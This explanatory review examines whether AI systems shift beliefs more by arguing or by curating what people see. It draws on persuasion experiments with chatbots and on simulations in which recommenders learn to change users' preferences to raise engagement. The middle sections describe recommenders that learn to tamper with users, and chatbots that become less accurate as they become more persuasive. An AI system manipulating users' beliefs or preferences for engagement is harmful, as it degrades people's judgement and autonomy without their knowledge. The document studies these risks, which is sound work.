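# Can AI systems shape beliefs by curating experience rather than arguing?

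## Arguments, curated experience and how influence is measured

AI systems change what people believe in two broad ways, by giving them reasons and by choosing what they see. Chatbots explain, advise and argue. Social media feeds, search tools and AI assistants choose much of the news their users read and many of the people they come across. Researchers disagree about which route poses the greater risk to what people believe, partly because they compare different measures of influence, such as the size of an effect in a laboratory, the size of the audience and how long a change lasts.

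A person may have no firm view on whether crime in her city is rising. A chatbot can tell her that it is and cite burglary figures and a police report. She can check the figures, ask for others, or reject the claim. A feed can lead her to the same belief by showing her more crime reports than before, all accurate and presented without comment among posts on other topics. She has no claim to reject in this case because nobody has made one about the trend.

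Influence, in what follows, means any change in a person's beliefs or attitudes that a system causes, by whatever route. A belief is what someone takes to be true (crime is rising). An attitude is how favourably she regards something (the police, the mayor). An argument is an attempt to change a view by stating claims and reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Curated experience is what a person sees, meets or undergoes because a system selected, ordered, withheld or generated it, without a stated case for a view. A curating system has several means at its disposal:

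- It can select, by picking crime reports out of everything published that day.
- It can order, by putting a stabbing at the top and a school opening far below it.
- It can withhold the annual statistics that show a fall.
- It can generate a realistic video of a robbery that never happened.
- It can play a person, such as a friendly companion who mentions being afraid to walk home.
- It can act for the user. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, might route all her walks around one district, so that she never finds out how quiet it is.

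Many cases combine argument with curated experience. A chatbot that argues for longer prison sentences by telling the story of one burgled widow offers both a reason and an experience. An assistant's summary of crime figures may be true in every sentence but omit a fact that would change the picture. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, explains that such summaries matter more than they used to because a language model compresses searching, filtering, synthesis and explanation into one fluent answer, whereas a search engine returned a ranked list of competing sources. The reader gets an argument whose premises the system has already selected. Newspaper headlines can be selective in the same way. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was a true report about nine military ballots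 in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The headline omitted the number of ballots.

The practical way to classify mixed studies like these is by whether the experimenters varied the arguments people heard or the selection of information and experiences that reached them.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Both argument and curation can be used to persuade honestly or to manipulate. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that instils false beliefs. Coercion, which works by threats and irresistible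 incentives, falls outside persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

A chatbot that argues from invented statistics is also manipulating. But a person can consent to curation, for example by asking a recommender system to steer her towards learning more mathematics, a case described in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). The same paper observes that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, so influence alone doesn't show that a system is doing something wrong.

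The boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation is also blurry. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that it is hard to maintain in practice, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, gives the selective use of facts as a case with no clear dividing line. Even sound reasons can lead someone wrong if she lacks a relevant fact. In El-Sayed and colleagues' example, a person has good grounds for giving a child a nutritious meal but no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. If that is right, a system that controls what she knows can steer her conclusions without changing how she reasons.

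Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), substantially revised in 2026, sorts most theories into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential definition, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, is hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits a slanted feed fairly well, but it fits nagging and guilt trips poorly because people can easily notice them.

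Two puzzles in the entry bear on curation. The first is that many theorists separate manipulating a person's mind from rearranging her situation, yet Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, does both when he drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. At that moment he arranges for Othello to come across evidence rather than arguing with him. The second puzzle is whether manipulation requires intent. An algorithm may test many versions of a page and keep whichever raises engagement (clicks, replies, likes and viewing time). The result can be a page that we would call manipulative if a person had designed it, although the algorithm intends nothing. Some philosophers drop the requirement of intent, some say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and some blame designers for taking too little care.

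Experimenters can measure a change in belief without settling what to call its cause. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics (harm in the process) and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change (a proxy for harm in the outcome). The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much beliefs and behaviour changed.

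### Four questions and three positions

Whether argument or curated experience is riskier depends on four things: how much each moves a person per exposure, how many people it reaches, how long its effects last, and how hard it is to notice and resist. Argument could easily be riskier on only some of these measures.

Argument is in principle a more visible form of influence than curation, but people can still miss it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as about equally likable and convincing, although the persuasive one had shifted their moral judgements and the shift persisted 14 days later. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect, while a plain "AI-generated" label did little. With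 curation, there may be nothing to label. As *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) points out, a lone user sees only her own filtered version of the world. The selection becomes visible only when she compares her version with other people's or when outsiders audit the algorithm.

Writers on the subject hold roughly three positions. Some regard argument as the main danger. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an early forum essay, argued that persuasive AI poses risks somewhat distinct from those of power-seeking AI, though its writer was unsure whether to count it as a separate threat. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that conversation changes the risk because a chatbot can adjust its tactics to each reply, a long relationship allows influence in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews the vast number of exchanges. Laboratory results have made this position more plausible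 by showing that chatbots move political views further than static messages do.

Others think that curation matters more. Crawford (2024), in *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines*, expects personal agents to direct "what we buy, where we go, and what we read", and argues that this power lies in the system's design, which users can't change through their prompts. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *We're getting the social media crisis wrong* that social media does more harm by distorting the public's understanding of itself than by spreading false claims. Both are essays, and Farrell asks readers to treat his claims with scepticism. Curation could also benefit people. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that a personal agent might protect its user against other people's manipulation and deception.

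Sceptics think that fears about both AI argument and AI curation are overblown. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews the 2024 elections and concludes that commentators overestimated the influence of generative AI, which was smaller than that of traditional sources. One reason Simon and Altay give, in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, is that mass persuasion is inherently difficult. Simon adds that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them in a conversation. This is a strong reply to fears about argument but a weaker one to fears about curation, because a feed already has its users' attention. On curation, the sceptics' case has to rest on field experiments with feeds, several of which found little or no change in political attitudes.

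### How researchers measure influence

People who choose to talk to a political chatbot differ from people who don't, so comparing their opinions afterwards reveals little about the chatbot's effect. Random assignment solves this by letting chance decide who gets the treatment and who goes into a control group. In a large enough sample, the groups then differ, on average, only in the treatment.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran a typical experiment of this kind in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition, watch a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or watch an unrelated placebo video. The study was preregistered, meaning its hypotheses and planned analysis were public before the results were in.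 On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.363 points relative to the placebo, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.349. Five weeks later, 3,412 participants answered again, and the chatbot's effect was 0.206 points, or 57% of its initial size.

How to interpret a measured effect depends on what the control group received. In the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, people rated their belief from 0 to 100 and then either talked with a chatbot or turned over information cards. The researchers had picked the cards to favour one option, so the difference between the groups shows what a conversation adds to a slanted selection of facts. It doesn't include any effect the selection had by itself. Studies of feeds have a similar difficulty because everyone in them sees a feed, so the result is always a difference between two ways of choosing posts.

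Scales vary between studies, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary in a group. A common scale in political research is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group or party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Subtracting a person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own gives a measure of affective polarization, the gap in warmth between the two. If thermometer ratings have an SD of 20 points, a treatment that raises them by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. When ratings follow a bell curve, that moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. The SD depends on who took part, however. It is small in a group of like-minded people, so the same 2-point change looks bigger when expressed in SDs.

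Asking people whether a message was persuasive is a poor substitute for measuring whether they changed their minds, and Chen and colleagues fault OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such ratings. Yes-or-no measures miss changes in the strength of a belief, as *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out. Someone who goes from 55% to 75% sure that crime is rising has not switched sides and would count as unmoved. If feeds change beliefs in small steps, yes-or-no measures will understate their influence most.

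### From one person to a population

To compare the routes across a whole population, one can multiply three numbers:

average influence = reach × effect × share that persists

Reach is the proportion of people exposed. Effect is the average shift in belief among them. The share that persists is the fraction of that shift still present when it matters, such as on election day.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied the first two terms to COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they measured how 130 headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated in randomized experiments, used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, and multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had seen the link. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as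 false did the most damage per view but drew only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total as the flagged ones. A single headline about a doctor who died two weeks after his injection had 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged stories together. The totals are estimates that assume headlines affect people in a feed as they do in a survey. Still, the gap is so large that ranking stories by effect per view would have misidentified which group did more harm overall.

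The same sum works for a conversation and a feed. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Conversation | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people reached | 2% | 60% |
| Average shift among them | 0.3 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Average over the population at first | 0.006 SD | 0.018 SD |
| Share of the shift left after six weeks | 50% | 10% |
| Average over the population after six weeks | 0.003 SD | 0.0018 SD |

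The conversation has ten times as much effect on each person who has it, but the feed initially has three times as much influence overall. After the effects fade, the conversation has more. In general, the feed stays ahead only if the share of its effect that persists is more than a third of the share that persists for the conversation.

That comparison assumes that both stop after the first measurement, but feeds usually continue. If a feed adds 0.0015 SD each day and 5% of the accumulated shift fades daily, the shift levels off when the daily gain equals the daily loss, at 0.0015 / 0.05 = 0.03 SD. It stays there for as long as the person keeps scrolling, then falls to about a tenth of that level within six weeks of quitting. So an effect that fades quickly can still be permanent in practice if the exposure continues, and an experiment that exposes people only once will not detect this.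 The effect of a chatbot that someone talks to every day would build up in the same way.

Real values for these terms are hard to find, and the ranking can depend on a guess. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, 8,253 people saw the paid version of the advertisement and 73 of them held a conversation of at least two statements. From trials like this, they estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary video ads. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect in the real world and that the ads would keep 1% of theirs, the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave. With the median expert's figure of 14%, the same calculation gives a cost of about $7 per persuaded voter for the video ads.

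An average also doesn't show whose beliefs changed or in which direction. If 2% of a country of 100 million shift by 0.3 SD, two million people have changed substantially, which might matter a great deal if they live in one marginal district. A feed that shows crime to half its users and quiet streets to the other half could push the two groups apart while the average change stayed at zero.

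## Models of how selected experience misleads and why a system would select it

A feed can mislead its users even when every item in it is true. Suppose that 10% of encounters with some group of people go badly, and that a feed is five times as likely to show a bad encounter as a good one. Out of 100 encounters, the 10 bad ones then carry as much weight as 50 good ones, so bad encounters make up 50 / (50 + 90), or about 36%, of what a user sees.

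Her conclusion depends on what she assumes about the feed. If she treats the reports as a random sample, an error known as selection neglect, she settles on a rate of 36%. More scrolling makes her more confident without correcting the error, and after 1,400 reports the usual 95% margin of error around her estimate is about 2.5 percentage points. If she knows about the factor of five, she can correct for it. The odds of bad to good in her feed are 50 to 90, and dividing by five gives 10 to 90, or a rate of 10%.

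To make the correction, she needs to know how strongly the feed favors bad encounters, and she can't learn that from the feed itself. If she guesses that it doubles the odds of seeing one, she estimates that 22% of encounters go badly. If she guesses that it multiplies the odds by ten, she estimates 5%. Her feed would also look exactly the same if it were unselective and 36% of encounters went badly. To rule that out, she would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a random sample of encounters or a statement from the feed's operator. Even then, the factor may differ between users and change from week to week. Many people don't attempt a correction at all. In Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), a substantial fraction of participants treated the information they saw as all there was.

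Fact-checking doesn't catch the error because it checks reports one at a time, and the proportion that misleads her isn't stated in any of them. Arguments can mislead in a similar way. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot told to use only accurate information still raised belief in conspiracy theories somewhat by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context, although the restriction made it less persuasive.

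### Users who know about the selection

Knowing that a feed is selective offers limited protection, because a user who is slightly wrong about how it selects can become confident in a false conclusion. Suppose the feed is five times as likely to show any given bad encounter as any given good one, but the user thinks it is only four times as likely. She is trying to decide whether 10% or 13% of encounters go badly, and the true rate is 10%. She would expect 31% of her feed to be bad if the rate were 10%, and 37% if it were 13%. She sees 36%, which fits the wrong answer better. If she starts undecided and updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then after 1,000 reports she will typically give odds of about 140 to 1 in favour of 13%.

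Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2023), in *Learning from Shared News*, prove that selective sharing among friends can make people's beliefs diverge. Everyone in their model gets the same quantity and quality of first-hand information, knows that some friends share selectively, and updates by Bayes's rule. Beliefs can diverge if people misjudge their friends' sharing even slightly, and people can end up at opposite extremes when first-hand information becomes plentiful. The result holds without fake news or media bias, so Bowen and colleagues conclude that eliminating both would not be enough to reduce polarization. They also find that news aggregators, another form of curation, can curb it.

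*Learning from Viral Information* (2022) models users who avoid this misjudgement because they know exactly how the feed samples stories and correct for it. They also prefer to share stories they think are true. But the feed favours popular stories, so if false stories get ahead in shares, later users see more of them, come to believe them and share them in turn. This can persist even if true stories outnumber false ones. Knowing the selection rule therefore solves the problem in the simple calculation above, where the pool of encounters is fixed, but not always in a feed whose contents depend on what earlier users believed.

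### Why changing a user can pay

A feed might favour bad encounters because people click on them. Less obviously, seeing an item can change what a person clicks on later, and a system that learns from several rounds of behaviour can use that change to get more clicks.

In a hypothetical example, a recommender shows one item per round and earns a point for each click. A user clicks on a moderate item with probability 0.6 whenever she sees one. The first time she sees an extreme item, she clicks on it with probability 0.4. Seeing it changes her tastes, and from then on she clicks on extreme items with probability 0.9.

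| Rounds | Expected clicks, moderate item every time | Expected clicks, extreme item every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

A system that counts only the next click will show the moderate item, but one that adds up clicks over three rounds will show the extreme item, because doing so loses 0.2 clicks in the first round and gains 0.3 in each later round. The second system can learn to do this by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. It tries different items on many users, records their clicks over several rounds, and repeats the early choices that led to the highest totals. It doesn't need to represent the user's opinions, because the change in her tastes shows up in the records as a higher total.

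Over three rounds, the extreme item wins only if the user's click rate rises above 0.7 after the first showing. It also loses if more than about 22% of users leave the platform after seeing it once.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a user called Bob dislikes conspiracy content. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him some, but that exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later exposure at 100. The system breaks even after two rounds and is ahead from the third. The paper also proves a more general result for models in which a user has two possible sets of preferences and can switch only once. If the long-run average reward is higher after the switch, a system that maximises the user's reactions as they occur will always cause the switch, provided it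 plans far enough ahead.

Stopping the system from planning ahead is an obvious remedy, but it can create other problems. In another example from the paper, clickbait gets an immediate click but erodes the user's trust. A system that looks only one step ahead always shows it because the loss comes later, while a system with a longer horizon avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. No choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

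### Simulated recommenders

An incentive matters only if a learning algorithm finds it, and several groups have used simulated users to test whether algorithms do. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive weren't there. Designers hope for this when they build a system that optimizes only for the present round.

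To see whether a change in training could reveal such an incentive, the researchers added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many copies of an algorithm side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In a simple test, an algorithm could give up half a point in the current round to gain a full point in the next. The baseline algorithms almost never made this trade, but those with the outer loop and a large population often did, even though each copy learned only from its present reward. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, made the trade in three of five runs without the outer loop.

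In a simulated news service, the outer loop raised accuracy faster and also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so stronger systems were more likely to exploit the incentive. The researchers then tried rotating the copies among separate environments so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the minimal tests but not in the news service.

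Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a useful test for this behaviour. A recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not change users' preferences. In their simulation, a Q-learning system recommended 30 political articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan.

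The system learned a three-stage strategy. For a left-leaning user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying her politics, the second quarter showing her mainly right-wing articles, and the second half showing her the left-wing articles that she was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse for right-leaning users and did not use the strategy on centrists. A crude alternative, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Tampering therefore brought little extra engagement, yet the system learned to tamper every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

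A designer might hope to detect such a strategy before releasing a system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose training a model on records of what past users saw and chose, then using it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They compare the predicted preferences with the user's initial preferences and with those she would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for natural change. They then lower the system's score if it relies on items that the user would not have liked under these reference preferences.

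The table shows average total engagement in their simulation, valued according to each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences the user ends up with along the way | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got the most engagement, but from items that had no value to users by their original standards. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The one-step system moved users in the same direction as the planning system, but less.

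These figures were calculated using direct access to the simulated users' preferences, which no company would have for real users. When Carroll and colleagues used their trained model to estimate the scores instead, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one. But the model's estimate of the unpenalised planning system's combined score was 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. A company using such a model as a safety check could underestimate how manipulative a system is.

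Later work treats this as a control engineering problem. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) design recommendations that penalise polarisation and departures from the opinions people would settle on without a recommender. A related paper, *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), proves that opinions in its model can grow without bound if the designer gives engagement too much weight relative to the penalties.

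Any penalty requires someone to choose which preferences to use as the standard. Holding people to their initial preferences can trap a person who would have changed her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

All of these results about recommenders that shift preferences come from simulated users or mathematical proofs. They show that ordinary learning methods can discover how to change people, if people change in the way the researchers assumed.

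### A popularity ranking with real participants

Extreme content can also spread when the system doesn't plan ahead and users' preferences don't change. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models a site that ranks ten news items by popularity. A click adds one point to an item, and a like or share adds a bonus of η points. The site can also keep separate rankings for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users. Activity from outside a group counts for 1 − λ of its normal value in that group's ranking, so everyone sees the same list at λ = 0, and each group's list reflects only its own activity at λ = 1.

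In the model, people click more on items near the top, prefer items from their own side, and like and share more if their views are extreme. If likes and shares earn a large bonus, extreme users affect the ranking disproportionately. The items they favour move up, so less extreme users on the same side click on them more.

The first experiment measured these habits in 432 Americans. For each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), participants stated their own position, clicked on one of ten articles about the same event, listed in random order, and reported whether they would like or share it. Moving an article up one place made it about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. Participants chose articles that matched their position more often than chance would predict, by a factor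 of about 2 for centrists and 1.5 for people at the extremes. About half of those at either extreme said they would like or share the article they clicked, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to their clicks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a neutral ranking (λ = 0, η = 0) or to a fully personalised one that heavily rewarded engagement (λ = 1, η = 100). Under the personalised ranking, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and about 15–20% less on centrist articles. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. In the list for right-leaning users, extreme-right articles had an average position of 3.2, compared with 7.7 in the neutral list. The simulations had predicted this pattern of clicks with a correlation of 0.97.

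The experiment is better evidence than a pure simulation, but it has several weaknesses. It compared only the two combined settings, so the claim that personalization affects polarization more than the engagement bonus does is supported only by simulations. The results also varied by topic. Extreme consumption did not rise significantly for climate change, and polarization did not rise for gender policies. Each person's clicks changed the list for the next person, so the clicks were not independent. The differences remained significant when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but they had only three lists for each topic and ranking, too few to test whole lists against each other.

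The more important limitation here is that D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on, not what they believed afterwards. A user could click on more extreme articles without changing her mind about anything. If she also neglects selection, the first calculation in this section suggests that her beliefs about the world would shift, but the experiment didn't test this.

### How realistic the assumptions are

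Most models of planning recommenders wrongly treat users as passive. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants behaved differently depending on what the researchers told them about the algorithm and about whether they would receive personalised recommendations. In a survey afterwards, some said they helped the algorithms on platforms they used to learn their tastes, and some said they hid information from them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) shows mathematically that people who adjust how much recommended content they consume can avoid moving towards a platform's position. It leaves for future work platforms that respond when users' opinions shift. Users also have to notice that their views are drifting before they can resist.

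The models also differ in how they assume preferences change. Krueger and colleagues assume that a left-wing user who sees right-wing articles becomes more interested in them, while Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that she becomes more left-wing. In the 2022 simulations by Carroll and colleagues, she drifts towards whichever tastes she expects the feed to satisfy most easily. A strategy that works under one of these assumptions could backfire under another, so the simulations are a poor guide to which way a real feed would push people. The effect of recommendations also depends on the range of available content. In the simulations of *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (2025), recommendations did little to change opinions when the content covered many stances. When it covered fewer, including neutral content reduced polarization.

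The evidence on whether deployed systems plan ahead is mixed. *Optimal Control Synthesis* cites a 2025 survey in which Dean and colleagues argue that designers build most recommendation systems without an explicit model of how users and algorithms shape one another. But some systems do reward effects beyond the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest has deployed for deeper sessions and for users adopting uses of the site beyond their established interests. The second kind rewards the system for a change in the user, though encouraging someone to take up a new interest is very different from changing her politics.

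A company can also select for long-term influence without building a system that plans. Pinterest tested its new rewards in randomized experiments and found that they improved engagement and retention. If a company regularly compares versions of a feed in this way and keeps the winner, the process resembles Krueger and colleagues' outer loop and will favour any version that changes users in profitable ways, even if each version optimizes only one step ahead. The size of this effect in practice is unknown, since none of these studies measured it.

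### Influence with and without intent

A curating system can therefore mislead people even if nobody wants it to. The ranking in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment only counts clicks, likes and shares. A feed can also withhold a subject by accident, as *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains. If the feed rarely shows a user some category of content, she has few chances to respond to it, so the system doesn't learn that she might be interested.

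*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) compares deliberate and accidental selection in one model. Simulated scientists choose between a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often, for example 55% of the time. They test the treatment they favour and share the results with one another. Policy makers run no tests and begin sceptical of the new treatment. They hear results from some of the scientists and update by Bayes's rule. A propagandist then sends the policy makers additional genuine results, but only those that happen to make the new treatment look worse.

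Small studies give the propagandist many misleading results to pass on. If each study has ten patients and the true success rate is 55%, about 26% of honest studies will find that the treatment works less than half the time. In many of the simulations, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one study in a thousand would be misleading in this way, and the propagandist would have almost no effect. Adding scientists did not generally help policy makers who listened to a fixed number of them, because it also gave the propagandist more misleading results to pass on.

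Part of the effect came from repetition, because policy makers could hear the same result from a scientist and again from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern remained. They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Even this journalist slowed the policy makers' acceptance of the better treatment.

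An owner's intent can also remove the need for a recommender to plan ahead. In the example with moderate and extreme items, the system chose the extreme item only because it planned ahead and the user's tastes changed. Suppose the system's owner wants to promote the extreme view and adds 0.3 points whenever the extreme item appears. The extreme item then scores 0.7 in the first round against 0.6 for the moderate item, so even a system that considers only the next click will show it. Limiting how far the system plans ahead therefore no longer removes the incentive to show the extreme item.

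The effects on a population would differ too. A system optimized for engagement follows each user's clicks, which moved the left and the right in opposite directions in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment. An owner with a preferred view can push everyone the same way if they accept losing some clicks.

Owners of large feeds are also less likely than the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations to run short of true but unrepresentative material. In the example at the start of this section, an owner who wanted users with selection neglect to believe that half of all encounters go badly would only have to raise the factor from five to nine. The main constraint would be what those users learn elsewhere. Policy makers in the simulations were harder to deceive when they heard directly from more scientists. People with several sources of information outside the owner's control should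 be harder to deceive for the same reason.

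## Experiments on AI that argues, in the laboratory and in daily use

The effect of an argument is easier to measure than the effect of a feed, because researchers can pay people to discuss one topic with a chatbot. These experiments provide a baseline for the studies of curation in later sections, though it is an open question whether the effects also occur when people aren't paid to take part.

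### Paid conversations about politics

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what Simon calls probably the largest public study of its kind. UK adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 political issues. Simon puts the number of people at more than 42,000, while the manuscript reports 76,977 participants, perhaps because some took part more than once. Participants could collect their payment after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

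People who talked with GPT-4.5 ended up 10.5 points closer to the position it argued for than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, these shifts are about 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations.

Reading a short text, without any conversation, produced about two-thirds of this effect. People who only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved by 6.9 points, and talking with the model added another 3.6. For an earlier version of GPT-4o, the figures were 6.1 and 2.9. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their study was smaller and may have missed a difference of this size.

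Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive. In the table below, post-training is the further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The reward model is a second model that predicts how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the user's mind, so that the system can send the reply with the highest prediction.

| Change to the system | Gain in persuasion (points) |
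|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Personalisation had a small effect even when the researchers trained models on participants' attitudes, demographics and politics. None of their methods added more than one point. These methods tailored an argument to its audience, whereas personalising a feed changes which items people come across, so the result is weak evidence about feeds.

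The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of its effect, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Instructions to supply information worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values, but they reduced accuracy. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 62% when instructed to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since a model that the researchers told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

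Combining the most effective model, instructions and training would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations would be inaccurate.

When a model persuades by presenting many facts, the listener sees only a selection of the relevant ones, as she would in a slanted feed, but she can tell which conclusion they are meant to support. The study didn't test whether the same facts would have changed people's beliefs as much without a stated conclusion.

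### AI against skilled human persuaders

A shift of 10 points might be due more to how easily people change their survey answers than to AI. One check is to measure how far skilled people can move the same audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that did this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

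The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and got eight hours of paid preparation, and the best could win £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, the tournament's top performers by 7.2, the canvassers by 6.9, and the online workers by 4.7.

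The researchers then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters a further eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also limited an AI to a debater's speed and message length.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI in the same experiment |
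|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The limited AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. AI's advantage over skilled people therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver, and would probably shrink with an audience that skims or stops reading after a sentence or two.

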